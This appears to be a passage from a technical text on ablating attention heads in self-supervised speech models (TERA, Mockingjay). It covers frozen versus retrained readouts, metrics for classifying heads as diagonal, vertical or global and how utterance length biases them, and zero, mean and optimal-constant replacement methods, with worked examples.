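To look for evidence that a model uses the information a probe can decode, researchers can select heads with the probe and then remove them while the model performs its original task. The code for *probing via prompting* contains such a test for GPT-2, a text model trained to predict the next word. One script trains a probe on a linguistic task and selects heads at the same time. Another removes the "essential heads" and measures how well GPT-2 still predicts ordinary text. If its predictions get worse, GPT-2 used those heads to predict text. The heads may also carry other information, so worse predictions don't prove that GPT-2 used the linguistic information.

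### The encoder and the readout

TERA and Mockingjay were trained to reconstruct spectrograms, not to classify phonemes, so a claim about which heads matter for phoneme classification is about both the encoder and a particular readout. A different readout can change which heads matter. A readout that takes eight windows at once can use information from nearby frames directly, so it would probably depend less on diagonal heads than a readout that receives a single frame. The two phoneme studies also use different readouts. Yang and colleagues use one with a hidden layer, which after an ablation may still extract information that the linear readout of Gopinath and Rodriguez would miss.

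Measuring reconstruction shows how removing heads affects the task the encoder itself learned. Yang and colleagues found a large reconstruction loss after removing the most diagonal heads, which supports the view that the encoder uses these heads to represent spectral detail. This result does not show that the heads matter for phonemes in particular, because reconstruction also depends on the speaker's voice, loudness and background noise.

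### Frozen and retrained readouts

After removing heads, an experimenter can keep the readout as it was or train a new one. Write $f$ for the intact encoder, $g$ for the readout trained on it, $f_{-C}$ for the encoder without the heads in $C$, and $g'$ for a readout of the same type trained on the output of $f_{-C}$. The two possible measurements are

$$\Delta_{\text{frozen}}=S(f,g)-S(f_{-C},g),\qquad \Delta_{\text{retrained}}=S(f,g)-S(f_{-C},g')$$

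With a frozen readout, the experiment measures how much the existing system depends on the heads, because nothing can adapt to their absence. With a retrained readout, it measures how much phoneme information a readout of this type can still extract from the encoder's output. Suppose accuracy drops from 72% to 55% with the frozen readout and recovers to 69% with a retrained one. The original system lost 17 points, but the altered encoder's output still contains enough information for a new readout to recover 14 of them.

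Part of the accuracy lost with a frozen readout may come from a mismatch between the readout and the altered representation. For example, a head might add 2 to the same number in every frame's representation, whatever the sound. This constant carries no information about phonemes, but the readout learned its weights with the constant in place. Removing it shifts the scores of some phonemes relative to others, which may change many labels. A new readout can correct the shift by adjusting the constant it adds to each phoneme's score, and accuracy recovers fully.

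Retraining could always arrive at the old weights again, so a well-trained new readout should do about as well as the frozen one or better. This makes one of the four possible combinations suspicious:

| Frozen readout | Retrained readout | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays low | The altered encoder no longer provides the information in a form that this type of readout can use. |
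| Accuracy falls | Accuracy recovers | The original readout depended on the heads or could not handle the changed input, but enough information remains. |
| Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | The system does not need the heads, although it may have used them together with others that carry the same cue. |
| Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | Something probably went wrong in training, such as too few steps or overfitting. |

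Even when accuracy stays low after the experimenter retrains the readout, the removed heads may not have carried the missing information. Removing a head from TERA's first layer gives the other two layers input unlike any they were trained on, and they may destroy information that was still present. These layers could adapt only if the experimenter also retrained the encoder, which would change the model under study.

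### The argument for removing and retraining

Sara Hooker and colleagues made the best-known case for retraining in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which studied methods that rank pixels by their importance to an image classifier. Researchers often checked such a ranking by deleting the top pixels and measuring how far accuracy fell. Hooker and colleagues objected that an image with deleted pixels looks unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier might fail on it even if the deleted pixels contained nothing useful.

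The remove-and-retrain procedure deletes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, then trains a new classifier on the altered training images. Because the new classifier has learned from images with those pixels missing, if it still does worse, the deleted pixels must have held information that the remaining ones lack. By this standard, many popular ranking methods did no better than a random choice of pixels.

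The same concern applies to heads, since removing them gives the readout input unlike its training data. Retraining the readout avoids this, but the score then belongs to a different classifier, which may use evidence that the original one ignored. Suppose the original readout recognises [p] from the burst, using the output of head A. Head B carries information about how the next vowel begins, which also identifies the consonant, but the readout gives it almost no weight. After the experimenter removes A, a new readout learns to use B and accuracy recovers. The recovery shows that other evidence was available, even though the original system relied on A.

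The frozen readout is the right test for what a trained system relies on, provided that removing the heads does not make the encoder's output very different from what the readout was trained on. Retraining the readout is better for testing whether the heads provide information that the output otherwise lacks. Running both tests takes little compute, because a linear readout is small and the encoder does not need retraining.

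### Which readout the phoneme studies used

It is unclear which of these tests either study ran. Yang and colleagues write that they ablated attention "directly at inference time" and looked for an "immediate loss", which suggests a frozen readout. But they also describe the test as measuring how useful the "refined representations" are for other tasks, and say they trained the readouts for a fixed 50,000 steps. That could mean they trained a new readout for each set of removed heads. Gopinath and Rodriguez write that they trained for 50,000 steps "for all experiments", but don't say whether this includes the ablation.

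The descriptions of the released software do not resolve the question either. Gopinath and Rodriguez describe code that extracts, displays and categorises heads, and changes that make s3prl output attention heads, keys and queries, but they do not mention code for the masking runs. The overview of the S3PRL toolkit lists the 2020 study among the papers that used the toolkit. The overview covers pretraining encoders and using them in other tasks, but not removing heads.

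The 2024 results contain some hints that the readout was frozen and others that it was retrained after masking. With only the diagonal heads masked, accuracy fell far below its level with all heads masked. A frozen readout explains such a large fall more easily, since a retrained one could have learned to give little weight to whatever the vertical and global heads add. But the Turkish model lost only about 5 points with every head masked, which is surprisingly little for a readout that had not been trained on such input.

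If the readouts were frozen, the losses show that the trained systems depended on diagonal heads, though an unknown part of the losses may come from mismatch between the readouts and the altered encoders. If the readouts were retrained, the losses show that the altered encoders provided less usable phoneme information, which is weaker evidence about what the original readouts relied on. The small gains after removing vertical or global heads are just as ambiguous. With a frozen readout, a gain means that these heads were reducing the accuracy of a readout trained with them in place. With a retrained readout, it means that removing the heads made phonemes easier to separate in the encoder's output.

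## Grouping heads by the shape of their attention

A claim about diagonal heads needs a rule for deciding which heads are diagonal. Yang and colleagues wrote three formulas for this purpose, and Gopinath and Rodriguez reused them.

### Globalness, verticality and diagonality

Two of the three scores use entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of weights is spread. For weights $p_1,\dots,p_T$ that add up to 1, it is

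$$\mathbb{H}(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{T}p_k\ln p_k$$

where a weight of zero contributes nothing. Entropy is 0 when one frame has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln T$, when all $T$ frames have the same weight. The exponential of an entropy gives an equivalent number of frames. For example, an entropy of 1.386 matches an even spread over $e^{1.386}=4$ frames.

The scores for a head $h$ are averages over utterances $u$:

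$$G(h)=\mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{q=1}^{T}\mathbb{H}\big(A^h_u[q]\big)\right]$$

$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}_u\left[-\mathbb{H}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{q=1}^{T}A^h_u[q]\right)\right]$$

$$D(h)=-\mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{q=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{|q-k|}{T}\,A^h_u[q,k]\right)\right]$$

Globalness, $G$, is the average entropy of the rows $A^h_u[q]$. It is high when a typical frame spreads its attention widely.

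Averaging the rows gives the share of the head's total attention that each frame receives. Verticality, $V$, is the negative entropy of these shares. It ranges from $-\ln T$, when all frames receive equal attention, to 0, when every frame attends only to the same frame.

Diagonality, $D$, multiplies each weight by the distance it spans. One factor of $1/T$ averages over the rows, and the other turns the distance into a fraction of the utterance's length. The minus sign makes 0 the highest value, which a head gets if each frame attends only to itself.

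Gopinath and Rodriguez print $D$ without the sum over the rows $q$. The printed formula gives a separate number for each row, always between $-1/T$ and 0. Their average for Turkish is −0.250, which a single row could only reach in an utterance of fewer than four frames. The missing sum is therefore almost certainly a misprint rather than an error in their calculation.

### Scores for five small maps

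With $T=4$, all three scores are easy to work out by hand:

| Where each frame attends | $G$ | $V$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to itself (identity map) | 0 | −1.386 | 0 |
| Equally to all four frames (uniform map) | 1.386 | −1.386 | −0.3125 |
| Only to frame 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Equally to both frames of its block (1–2 or 3–4) | 0.693 | −1.386 | −0.125 |
| Half to itself, half to frame 2 | 0.520 | −1.074 | −0.125 |

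In the uniform map, the 16 distances between frames add up to 20. Each has a weight of 0.25, so the double sum is 5, and 5/16 is 0.3125. In the map with all attention on frame 2, the four distances are 1, 0, 1 and 2, which add up to 4, and 4/16 is 0.25.

The third map therefore scores as more diagonal than the uniform map, even though it has a vertical line and no diagonal. It scores higher because frame 2 is near the middle of the utterance, so no frame is far from it. If all attention were on frame 1 instead, $D$ would be −0.375, which is lower than for the uniform map. In long utterances, a uniform map scores about −1/3, while a single vertical line scores between −1/4 in the middle and −1/2 at either end. The order by $D$ among heads without a diagonal thus depends partly on where their vertical lines fall in the recordings. This affects the later part of the 2020 diagonality curve, which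 covers every head in the model.

The scores also constrain each other. The average of the rows is at least as spread out as the individual rows are on average, so $-V$ is always at least as large as $G$. A head with a globalness near the maximum of $\ln T$ must therefore have a verticality near the minimum. The difference $-V-G$, called mutual information in information theory, measures how much the attended frames depend on which frame is attending. It is 0 for the uniform map and for the map with all attention on frame 2, and 1.386 for the identity map.

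### Assignment by highest rank

Yang and colleagues put each head in the category where it ranked highest, and did not compare the scores themselves, because these may not be on the same numerical scale. If the five maps in the table belonged to five heads of one model, the ranks would be:

| Where each frame attends | Rank by $G$ | Rank by $V$ | Rank by $D$ | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only to itself | 4–5 | 3–5 | 1 | Diagonal |
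| Equally to all frames | 1 | 3–5 | 5 | Global |
| Only to frame 2 | 4–5 | 1 | 4 | Vertical |
| Equally within its block | 2 | 3–5 | 2–3 | Global or diagonal |
| Half to itself, half to frame 2 | 3 | 2 | 2–3 | Vertical or diagonal |

The rule works for the three pure patterns but not for the two mixed ones. The fourth map is block-diagonal, and its category depends on how one breaks its tie with the fifth map on the diagonality list. Yang and colleagues give no rule for ties. Two heads with almost the same map can therefore fall into different categories, and their labels don't show that the decision was close.

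Real models contain mixed heads. Gopinath and Rodriguez saw both block-diagonal and "vertical-diagonal" heads in TERA, and *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019) describes "partial diagonal" heads in text translation models, where most positions attend to themselves and some attend elsewhere. The block-diagonal heads are especially important because their blocks seem to follow phonemes. They are probably less likely to be misgrouped in practice than in the small example. A phoneme of five to ten TERA frames gives an entropy of 1.6 to 2.3, far below the English model's average globalness of 5.6, so such a head would rarely rank high as global.

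Some heads fit none of the three categories. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) reports that one head in a text model has the longest average attention distance (14.2 words or word pieces) and one of the lowest entropies (0.41). This head links repeated phrases that are far apart. Its attention is too focused to be global and too distant to be diagonal, and it isn't vertical because each word attends to a different place. A speech head that links distant frames of the same phoneme would have a similar shape, but the ranking would still assign it to one of the three categories.

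A head's category also depends on the other heads in the model. If the uniform head is removed from the five, the block-diagonal head ranks first for globalness and becomes a global head, although its own map is unchanged. Similarly, a model with only diagonal heads would still have one that ranks first for globalness.

The sizes of the categories are thus a poor basis for comparing models. Gopinath and Rodriguez found more vertical heads in the Turkish model, and they suggest that its smaller number of global heads may partly explain its lower accuracy. But a head counts as vertical if it ranks higher within its own model for verticality than for the other two scores, so the number of vertical heads does not show how vertical they are. Category size also affects the ablation, because masking a whole category removes more of the model when the category is larger.

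### The effect of utterance length

All three scores depend on the utterance length $T$. Both entropies have a maximum of $\ln T$, so a head that attends evenly to the whole utterance scores 5.86 on $G$ in an utterance of 350 frames and 6.91 in one of 1,000, although it behaves the same way in both. A head whose attention lies 5 frames away on average scores −0.014 on $D$ in the shorter utterance and −0.005 in the longer one, so it seems more diagonal when the recording is longer.

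This matters for the comparison between languages. Gopinath and Rodriguez report the following averages over all heads, here rounded to three decimal places:

| Score | English model | Turkish model | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globalness $G$ | 5.555 | 4.488 | 1.067 |
| Verticality $V$ | −6.919 | −5.853 | 1.066 |
| Diagonality $D$ | −0.118 | −0.250 | 0.132 |

They conclude that the Turkish heads are less global, more vertical and less diagonal on average. They mention that the utterances in their English example maps are longer than the Turkish ones, but don't adjust the scores for length. The calculations below, which are not in their paper, use the published averages and assume natural logarithms.

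The gaps in $G$ and $V$ are almost identical. Suppose both models had the same attention patterns, and each pattern stretched in proportion to the utterance. If the English utterances were $r$ times as long, every English head would score $\ln r$ higher on $G$ and $\ln r$ lower on $V$. A gap of 1.07 corresponds to $r=e^{1.07}\approx2.9$, so a 2.9-fold difference in utterance length could produce both gaps without any difference between the models.

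The real difference in length is probably at least that large. Hugging Face's *LibriSpeech* page lists 28,539 recordings in the 100-hour training set, or 12.6 seconds per recording. For Turkish, MFA's *Common Voice Turkish* page lists 65,625 recordings totaling 66.73 hours in version 9.0, or 3.7 seconds per recording. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) gives an average of 3.85 seconds for a version with 135 hours. Gopinath and Rodriguez used 108 hours, which is between these two versions in size, so the average English recording is about 3.3 to 3.4 times as long as the average Turkish one.

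These averages describe the whole corpora. The lengths of the ten utterances per language are unknown, but the scores set a minimum for their geometric mean. Since $V$ cannot be lower than $-\ln T$, an average of −6.919 requires a geometric mean of at least 1,012 frames, or 10.1 seconds. The Turkish average requires at least 348 frames, or 3.5 seconds. Both minimums are slightly below the corpus averages, as expected if the researchers drew ordinary recordings at random.

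The Turkish minimum is also very close to the length of a typical Turkish recording. If the ten utterances were typical, the average Turkish head had a verticality within about 0.1 of the lowest possible value. Most of the model's many "vertical" heads would then be only slightly vertical.

Length does not explain the gap in $D$ in the same way. If attention patterns stretched with the utterance, $D$ would not change, because it expresses distance as a share of length. If the patterns covered a fixed number of frames, $D$ would move closer to zero in longer utterances, but $G$ would stay the same. No single rule of this kind produces all three gaps, so part of the difference between the models may be real.

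Calling the Turkish heads less diagonal is misleading, because they probably attend to sound that is closer in time than the English heads do. Multiplying $-D$ by $T$ gives the average attention distance in frames. For typical recording lengths, this is about 149 frames (1.5 seconds) for English and 92 frames (0.9 seconds) for Turkish. The Turkish distance is a larger share of a much shorter recording.

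Within one model, all heads are scored on the same recordings, which removes part of the problem, but recording length can still change how they rank. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 41 neighbouring frames has an entropy of 3.71 at any length. A second head that spreads its attention evenly over a tenth of the utterance has an entropy of 3.56 with 350 frames and 4.61 with 1,000. The first head therefore ranks as more global than the second in short recordings but not in long ones.

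The same problem occurs with text. *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* (2021) scored heads in translation models by their average maximum attention weight and found that the pattern of scores varied with sentence length, because maximum weights shrink as sentences get longer.

### Other measures of diagonality

Shim, Choi and Sung (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Self Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition*, introduced cumulative attention diagonality, or CAD, to compare the layers of a speech recogniser. It measures how much attention falls within a window around the diagonal, and averages this over windows of every size:

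$$\mathrm{CAD}_h=\int_{0}^{1}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}A_h[i,j]\;\mathbb{1}\big[|i-j|\le r(T-1)\big]\,dr$$

Here $r$ is the reach of the window as a share of the longest possible distance, $T-1$. A weight that spans a distance $d$ lies inside the window once $r$ reaches $d/(T-1)$, so the integral counts it with a factor of $1-d/(T-1)$. Adding up all the weights gives, for a single utterance,

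$$\mathrm{CAD}_h=1+\frac{T}{T-1}\,D_h$$

CAD is therefore $D$ on a different scale. For $T=4$, it is 1 for the identity map, 0.583 for the uniform map and 0.667 for the map with all attention on frame 2. On recordings of equal length, it ranks heads in the same order as $D$, and it has the same weaknesses. Its main advantage is that it ranges from 0 to 1.

Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, divide the average distance in each row by the largest distance possible from that frame, which corrects for edge frames being able to attend further away than middle ones. They then subtract each result from 1 and average over the rows. On the same three maps, their measure gives 1, 0.5 and 0.625, so a central vertical line again gets a higher score for diagonality than uniform attention does.

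Alastruey, Ferrando and colleagues (2022), in *On the Locality of Attention in Direct Speech Translation*, pointed out that the window in CAD scales with sequence length. Raising $r$ by 0.1 widens it by 2 positions in a sequence of 11, but by 20 in a sequence of 101. They instead widened the window by a fixed number of positions. They also measured how much each position contributes to a layer's output, which depends on the values and the output projection as well as the attention weights.

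They found that a map can have a visible diagonal and still get a low diagonality score, because the rest of the attention may be spread too thinly to show in the picture. Suppose one head, in an utterance of 1,000 frames, gives 80% of its attention to the next frame and spreads the other 20% over the whole utterance. Its $D$ is about −0.067. A second head spreads its attention evenly over a band of 101 frames, about a second of speech, and scores about −0.025, so it counts as more diagonal than the first head, even though the first head's map shows a sharper line.

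The share of attention within a fixed distance, such as 10 frames on either side, gives the opposite result, with about 80% for the first head and 21% for the second. This share also stays nearly constant for local heads as the utterance gets longer. It is easier to interpret than $D$ for a claim about nearby frames, but the researcher has to choose the distance.

### Choices to make before the ablation

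The simplest way to avoid the length problem is to score all heads on excerpts of equal length. Three seconds, or 300 frames, would suit both LibriSpeech and Turkish Common Voice. The researcher should cut the audio before running the encoder, so that every row of the attention map still adds up to 1. Dividing the entropies by $\ln T$ does not fully correct for length, because a head that attends evenly to 21 frames would score 0.52 in an utterance of 350 frames and 0.44 in one of 1,000.

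Shim and colleagues left silent frames out of their analysis of attention maps and rescaled the remaining weights, because silence sometimes took up so much attention that the other patterns were hard to study. For an ablation, it would be sensible to calculate the scores with and without silence, since a head may look vertical only because it attends mainly to pauses.

Ten utterances is a small sample for assigning categories. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* also examined ten sentences per language pair and found that a head typically behaves the same way in all of them, so a small sample may be enough for heads with a clear pattern. Heads near the border between two categories are more sensitive to the sample. Scoring them on two separate sets of 100 utterances would show how many change category. This would not take much work, because Gopinath and Rodriguez already used 200 utterances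 per language for their phoneme relation maps.

Where possible, the analysis should use the scores rather than three labels. A researcher can plot the accuracy lost by removing each head against the head's average attention distance and entropy. If the model relies on nearby attention to classify phonemes, the loss should grow as the distance shrinks, including among the mixed heads. Removing whole groups still requires a cut-off, and heads that fall between the categories can form a separate group.

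The researcher should assign heads to groups before measuring accuracy, using recordings that are not part of the accuracy test. Otherwise, the researcher may be tempted to move a borderline head into the diagonal group after finding that removing it greatly reduces accuracy. The claim that diagonal heads matter most would then be partly true by definition.

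## Switching a head off correctly

After grouping the heads, the experimenter has to remove them from the trained model. A mistake at this stage rarely causes an error message, and the model's accuracy usually still changes, so a wrong intervention can give a plausible result.

### Three places to remove a head

Head $h$ adds $A_hV_hW^O_h$ to the running representation, which is its attention map times its values times its block of the output projection. The whole product is zero if any part of it is zero, so the experimenter can remove the head in any of three places:

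- **The attention map.** Set $A_h$ to zero after the softmax, as Yang and colleagues did.
- **The head's output.** Set $O_h=A_hV_h$ to zero in the table that holds all the heads' outputs side by side, before the output projection. In TERA, each of the 12 heads in a layer has 64 of the 768 numbers per frame, so the fourth head has numbers 193 to 256.
- **The output projection.** Set the block $W^O_h$ to zero. In the equations, this block is a set of rows. PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, stores the weights of a standard linear layer transposed, so in the code the block is a set of columns.

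In the earlier three-frame example, all three interventions set the first head's contribution to frame 2 to (0, 0) and leave the representation at (−0.50, 2.00). Every later layer then receives the same input in all three cases, so the final predictions are the same, apart from rounding.

The choice of method is a matter of convenience. Many fast implementations of attention never store the attention map, so the experimenter can't set it to zero. Changing the projection weights lets the experimenter still inspect the head's map and output, but the change stays in the model until the original weights are restored.

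The output projection usually adds a constant vector after summing the heads. This vector belongs to no single head, so ablation should leave it in place. The values often include a constant too. If they do, setting only the weights $W^V_h$ to zero doesn't remove the head, because each row of the attention map adds up to 1 and the head still outputs that constant at every frame.

### Two interventions that miss the head

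Lowering all of a head's scores before the softmax may seem like a way to weaken it, but it has no effect. If the experimenter subtracts the same number $c$ from every score $s_k$ in a row, the factor $e^{-c}$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_k-c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j-c}}=\frac{e^{-c}\,e^{s_k}}{e^{-c}\sum_j e^{s_j}}=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The scores for frame 2 in the example were 0, 2 and 1. Subtracting 2 from each gives −2, 0 and −1, but the weights are still 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The mistake is easy to make because attention code usually hides padding (the empty frames that fill up short recordings in a batch) by adding a large negative number to its scores. That works only because the scores of the real frames don't change. Overwriting every score with the same finite number gives all frames equal weight, and overwriting them all with minus infinity makes the softmax divide zero by zero.

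The other mistake is to zero the right numbers on the wrong side of the output projection. Take a layer with two heads whose outputs for one frame are single numbers, 3 and 1. The projection has the row (1, 1) for head 1 and (1, −1) for head 2, so the layer's attention output is

$$3\times(1,1)+1\times(1,-1)=(3,3)+(1,-1)=(4,2)$$

Head 1 is first in the list of heads, so the experimenter might set the first number of this result to zero:

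| Intervention | Attention output | What the intervention takes away |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | Nothing |
| Remove head 1 before the projection | (1, −1) | (3, 3), the contribution of head 1 |
| Zero the first number after the projection | (0, 2) | (4, 0), a mixture of both heads |

The 4 that is removed is the sum of 3 from head 1 and 1 from head 2. The 2 that remains is 3 from head 1 minus 1 from head 2. The intervention has therefore removed only part of each head's contribution. In TERA, each of the 768 numbers after the projection can likewise draw on all 12 heads.

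The table has the same shape before and after the projection, so this mistake doesn't produce an error message. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found it in an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. The measured effects were almost unrelated to those of correct ablation.

### What to put in the head's place

Zero is only one possible replacement. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. For frame $t$ of recording $u$, this is

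$$O_{h,t}(u)=\mu_h+\delta_{h,t}(u)$$

Zero ablation removes both the average $\mu$ and the deviation $\delta$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta$. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that zero ablation is equivalent to deleting the head, and mean ablation to replacing it with a constant.

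Later layers, like a frozen readout, depend on such a constant even if it carries no information about the phoneme. Suppose that one head outputs 6 at every frame, and that another adds 1 for [s] and 0 for [z]. A unit in the next feed-forward network subtracts 4 from the total and sets negative results to zero. In the intact model, the unit gives 3 for [s] and 2 for [z]. Mean ablation of the first head changes nothing, because the head's mean output is also 6. With zero ablation, the totals are 1 and 0, so the unit gives 0 for both sounds. Zero ablation therefore makes the first head look important for telling [s] from [z], although it carries no information about either.

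*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the head carried about the input. "Spoofing" is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the input as a different one, or as one unlike any in its training. In the example, all the damage from zero ablation is spoofing.

Four common replacements differ in how they can mislead later layers:

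| Replacement | What the later layers receive | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing from the head | They lose a constant that they were trained with. |
| Mean | The head's average output over many recordings | The average may be a value that the head never produces. |
| Resample | The head's output on another recording | A real output may carry evidence for the wrong phoneme. |
| Optimal constant | The constant that disturbs the predictions least | Even the best constant may carry some misleading information. |

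If a head outputs −1 for half of all frames and 1 for the other half, replacing its output with the average gives 0, which never occurs in the intact model. Resampling avoids this by using the head's real outputs from other recordings. But a [p] frame may then receive the output for an [s], which conflicts with the evidence from the other heads. Recordings also differ in length, so the experimenter must choose how to match their frames. Copying a continuous stretch keeps the smooth changes of real speech and avoids the jumps produced by drawing each frame at random, which the model does not normally process.

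To find the optimal constant, Li and Janson search for the vector $a$ that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones:

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_u\big[L\big(f_{h\leftarrow a}(u),\,f(u)\big)\big]$$

Here $f(u)$ denotes the intact model's predictions, $f_{h\leftarrow a}(u)$ denotes its predictions with the head's output fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. The search starts from the mean and proceeds by gradient descent. For phonemes, the predictions would be the frozen readout's probabilities, and the search should use recordings outside the test set.

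No replacement that is independent of the input can disturb the predictions less on average than the best constant. Resampling, for example, amounts to drawing a constant at random, and random constants cannot do better on average than the best one. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra damage from another method entirely to spoofing.

In mean ablation of a speech model, the replacement for a head's output should not depend on the input. An average taken within each recording still contains information about that recording. If a vertical head sends a summary of the speaker's voice to every frame, replacing its output with this average would leave the summary in place. Averaging separately for each phoneme would be worse, because the replacement would reveal the correct label. The mean should be taken over many recordings by many speakers, excluding padding.

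### How much the replacement matters

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". They ablated individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks and measured how far the predictions moved. They also ran a counterfactual method, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The damage column below is the inverse of the ratio they report for the median component:

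| Replacement | Damage relative to the optimal constant | Rank correlation with the counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | About 9 times | 0.590 |
| Resample | About 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Mean | About 3 times | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.907 |

By Li and Janson's reasoning, most of the damage from zero ablation came from the replacement rather than from the loss of information. The choice of ablation method also affects which components look important. Zero ablation agreed least with the counterfactual method, which they consider the best of the earlier measures when a suitable counterfactual exists. In speech, a suitable counterfactual would require two recordings with the same voice and timing that differ in one phoneme, such as "pat" and "bat". Speech synthesis might supply such pairs, but ordinary corpora do not.

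Their measure registers any movement in the predicted probabilities. Accuracy changes only when a different answer comes out on top, so the gap between methods may be smaller in studies that use accuracy. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ran both zero and mean ablation on the same five heads of Llama-3.1-8B, a text model with 1,024 heads. They had selected these heads because zeroing them damaged the model's performance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

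| Replacement | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 | −55.4 ± 9.4 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

Mean ablation did about nine tenths as much damage as zero ablation on both mathematical tests, even though the selection favoured heads sensitive to zeroing. Losing the heads' constant average output therefore explains little of the damage from zeroing.

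García-Carrasco and colleagues found a much larger difference between mean and zero ablation when they removed many heads from GPT-2 small. The model had to predict the third letter of an acronym, such as the "O" in "CEO". Starting from the last layer, they tested one component at a time and removed it permanently if the predictions changed by less than a set threshold. With mean ablation, they could replace all but two of the 144 heads and still get 100% accuracy, which made the model 33% smaller. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once they shrank the model by more than about 20%. They think zeroing is more likely to give later components input outside the range they were trained on. However, they computed the averages from prompts for the same task, so the averages may have kept information that all the prompts share.

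The number of heads zeroed could explain why these two studies differ. Five missing constants out of 1,024 may hardly affect later layers, while the errors from more than a hundred could add up. Missing constants may also account for part of the loss in the phoneme results, since Yang and colleagues zeroed 24 heads before the largest losses appeared and then zeroed more.

Mean ablation is not always more informative than zero ablation. Park and colleagues tried both on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They compared heads that had become active during reasoning training with heads active only in the model before that training. In a pilot on competition mathematics, mean ablation of five heads from either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. In the main experiment, zeroing five to ten heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0 for the reasoning heads and to 53.0 for the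 others. They preferred zero ablation, partly because their prompts varied too much to construct a suitable average, and partly because mean ablation barely separated the groups. The second reason is weak, because two groups that matter equally should give equal results.

For phoneme classification, it is sensible to run both zero and mean ablation. If removing the diagonal heads lowers accuracy by 20 points with zero ablation and 18 with mean ablation, the drop comes mainly from losing the variation in their output. If mean ablation lowers it by only 3 points, most of the drop under zero ablation came from losing the constant part of their output. When the two results differ widely, a third run with the optimal constant is useful.

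### Replacing only the attention map

All these methods replace the head's whole output, so they don't show whether its attention pattern was the important part. A head selects frames through $A_h$ and transforms their content through $V_h$ and $W^O_h$. To test the selection separately, the experimenter can replace $A_h$ with a different attention map and keep the values and the projection.

With an identity map, each frame attends only to itself, so the head's output becomes $V_h$. The frame keeps its own value and loses those of its neighbours. (Some researchers also use identity maps to make models cheaper to run.) With a uniform map, every weight is $1/T$ and each frame receives the average value of the whole recording. The head still draws on other frames but no longer selects among them. In the three-frame example with values 1, 2 and 3, the outputs are:

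| Attention map | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.42 | 2.15 | 2.58 |
| Identity | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Uniform | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The identity map is an especially useful test for diagonal heads. Researchers usually explain their importance by the evidence they collect from nearby frames, but a head that attends mostly to its own frame could also matter because it transforms that frame's content in a useful way. Zero and mean ablation remove both functions. Combining the results can separate them:

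| Result for a diagonal head | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls with mean ablation and with the identity map | The model uses what the head brings from other frames. |
| Accuracy falls with mean ablation but not with the identity map | The frame's own content is enough, and the neighbours add little. |
| Accuracy falls with mean ablation but not with the uniform map | An average over the recording is enough, and the head's focus on nearby frames adds little. |

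Both maps change how much a head's output varies within the recording. Averaging over neighbours normally smooths the output. The identity map removes this smoothing, so the output in the example ranges from 1 to 3 instead of from 1.42 to 2.58. The uniform map removes all variation. Later layers may not have been trained on either kind of output, so accuracy could drop even if the model doesn't need the original pattern. An unchanged score is more conclusive, because it shows that the model could do without that pattern.

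If a sharp diagonal head's line lies beside the main diagonal, as in the Mockingjay models, the identity map also adds something new, because the frame's own value may have had almost no weight before. A better test is to shift the identity map to match the head's usual offset. For a head that usually attends two frames back, every frame would take the value from exactly two frames back. If accuracy holds, a fixed position is enough and comparing queries and keys is unnecessary. If accuracy falls, the head's small adjustments to its position may matter, as they could for a block-diagonal head that follows phoneme boundaries.

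Replacing a head's attention map with a uniform one also tests whether the head was correctly grouped as global. A global head should change little, so if accuracy falls sharply, the head's map was more selective than the label suggests.

### Limited spans and layer normalisation

Yang and colleagues also changed the maps directly when they limited the attention span. They set the distant weights to zero after the softmax, so the remaining weights no longer added up to 1. In the three-frame example, this lowers the output for frame 1 from 1.42 to 1.15. Dividing the remaining weights by their total of 0.91 makes them add up to 1 again and gives an output of 1.26. The loss of frame 3 accounts for 0.16 of the drop, and the smaller total weight accounts for the other 0.11.

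The shrinkage is far greater for global heads. In a recording with 300 positions and a span of 10 on either side, a head with a uniform map keeps only 21 of its 300 equal weights, or 7%. The limit almost switches this head off, while a sharp diagonal head keeps nearly all of its weight. If accuracy improves, it may be because the global heads were weakened, not because distant sound is unhelpful in general.

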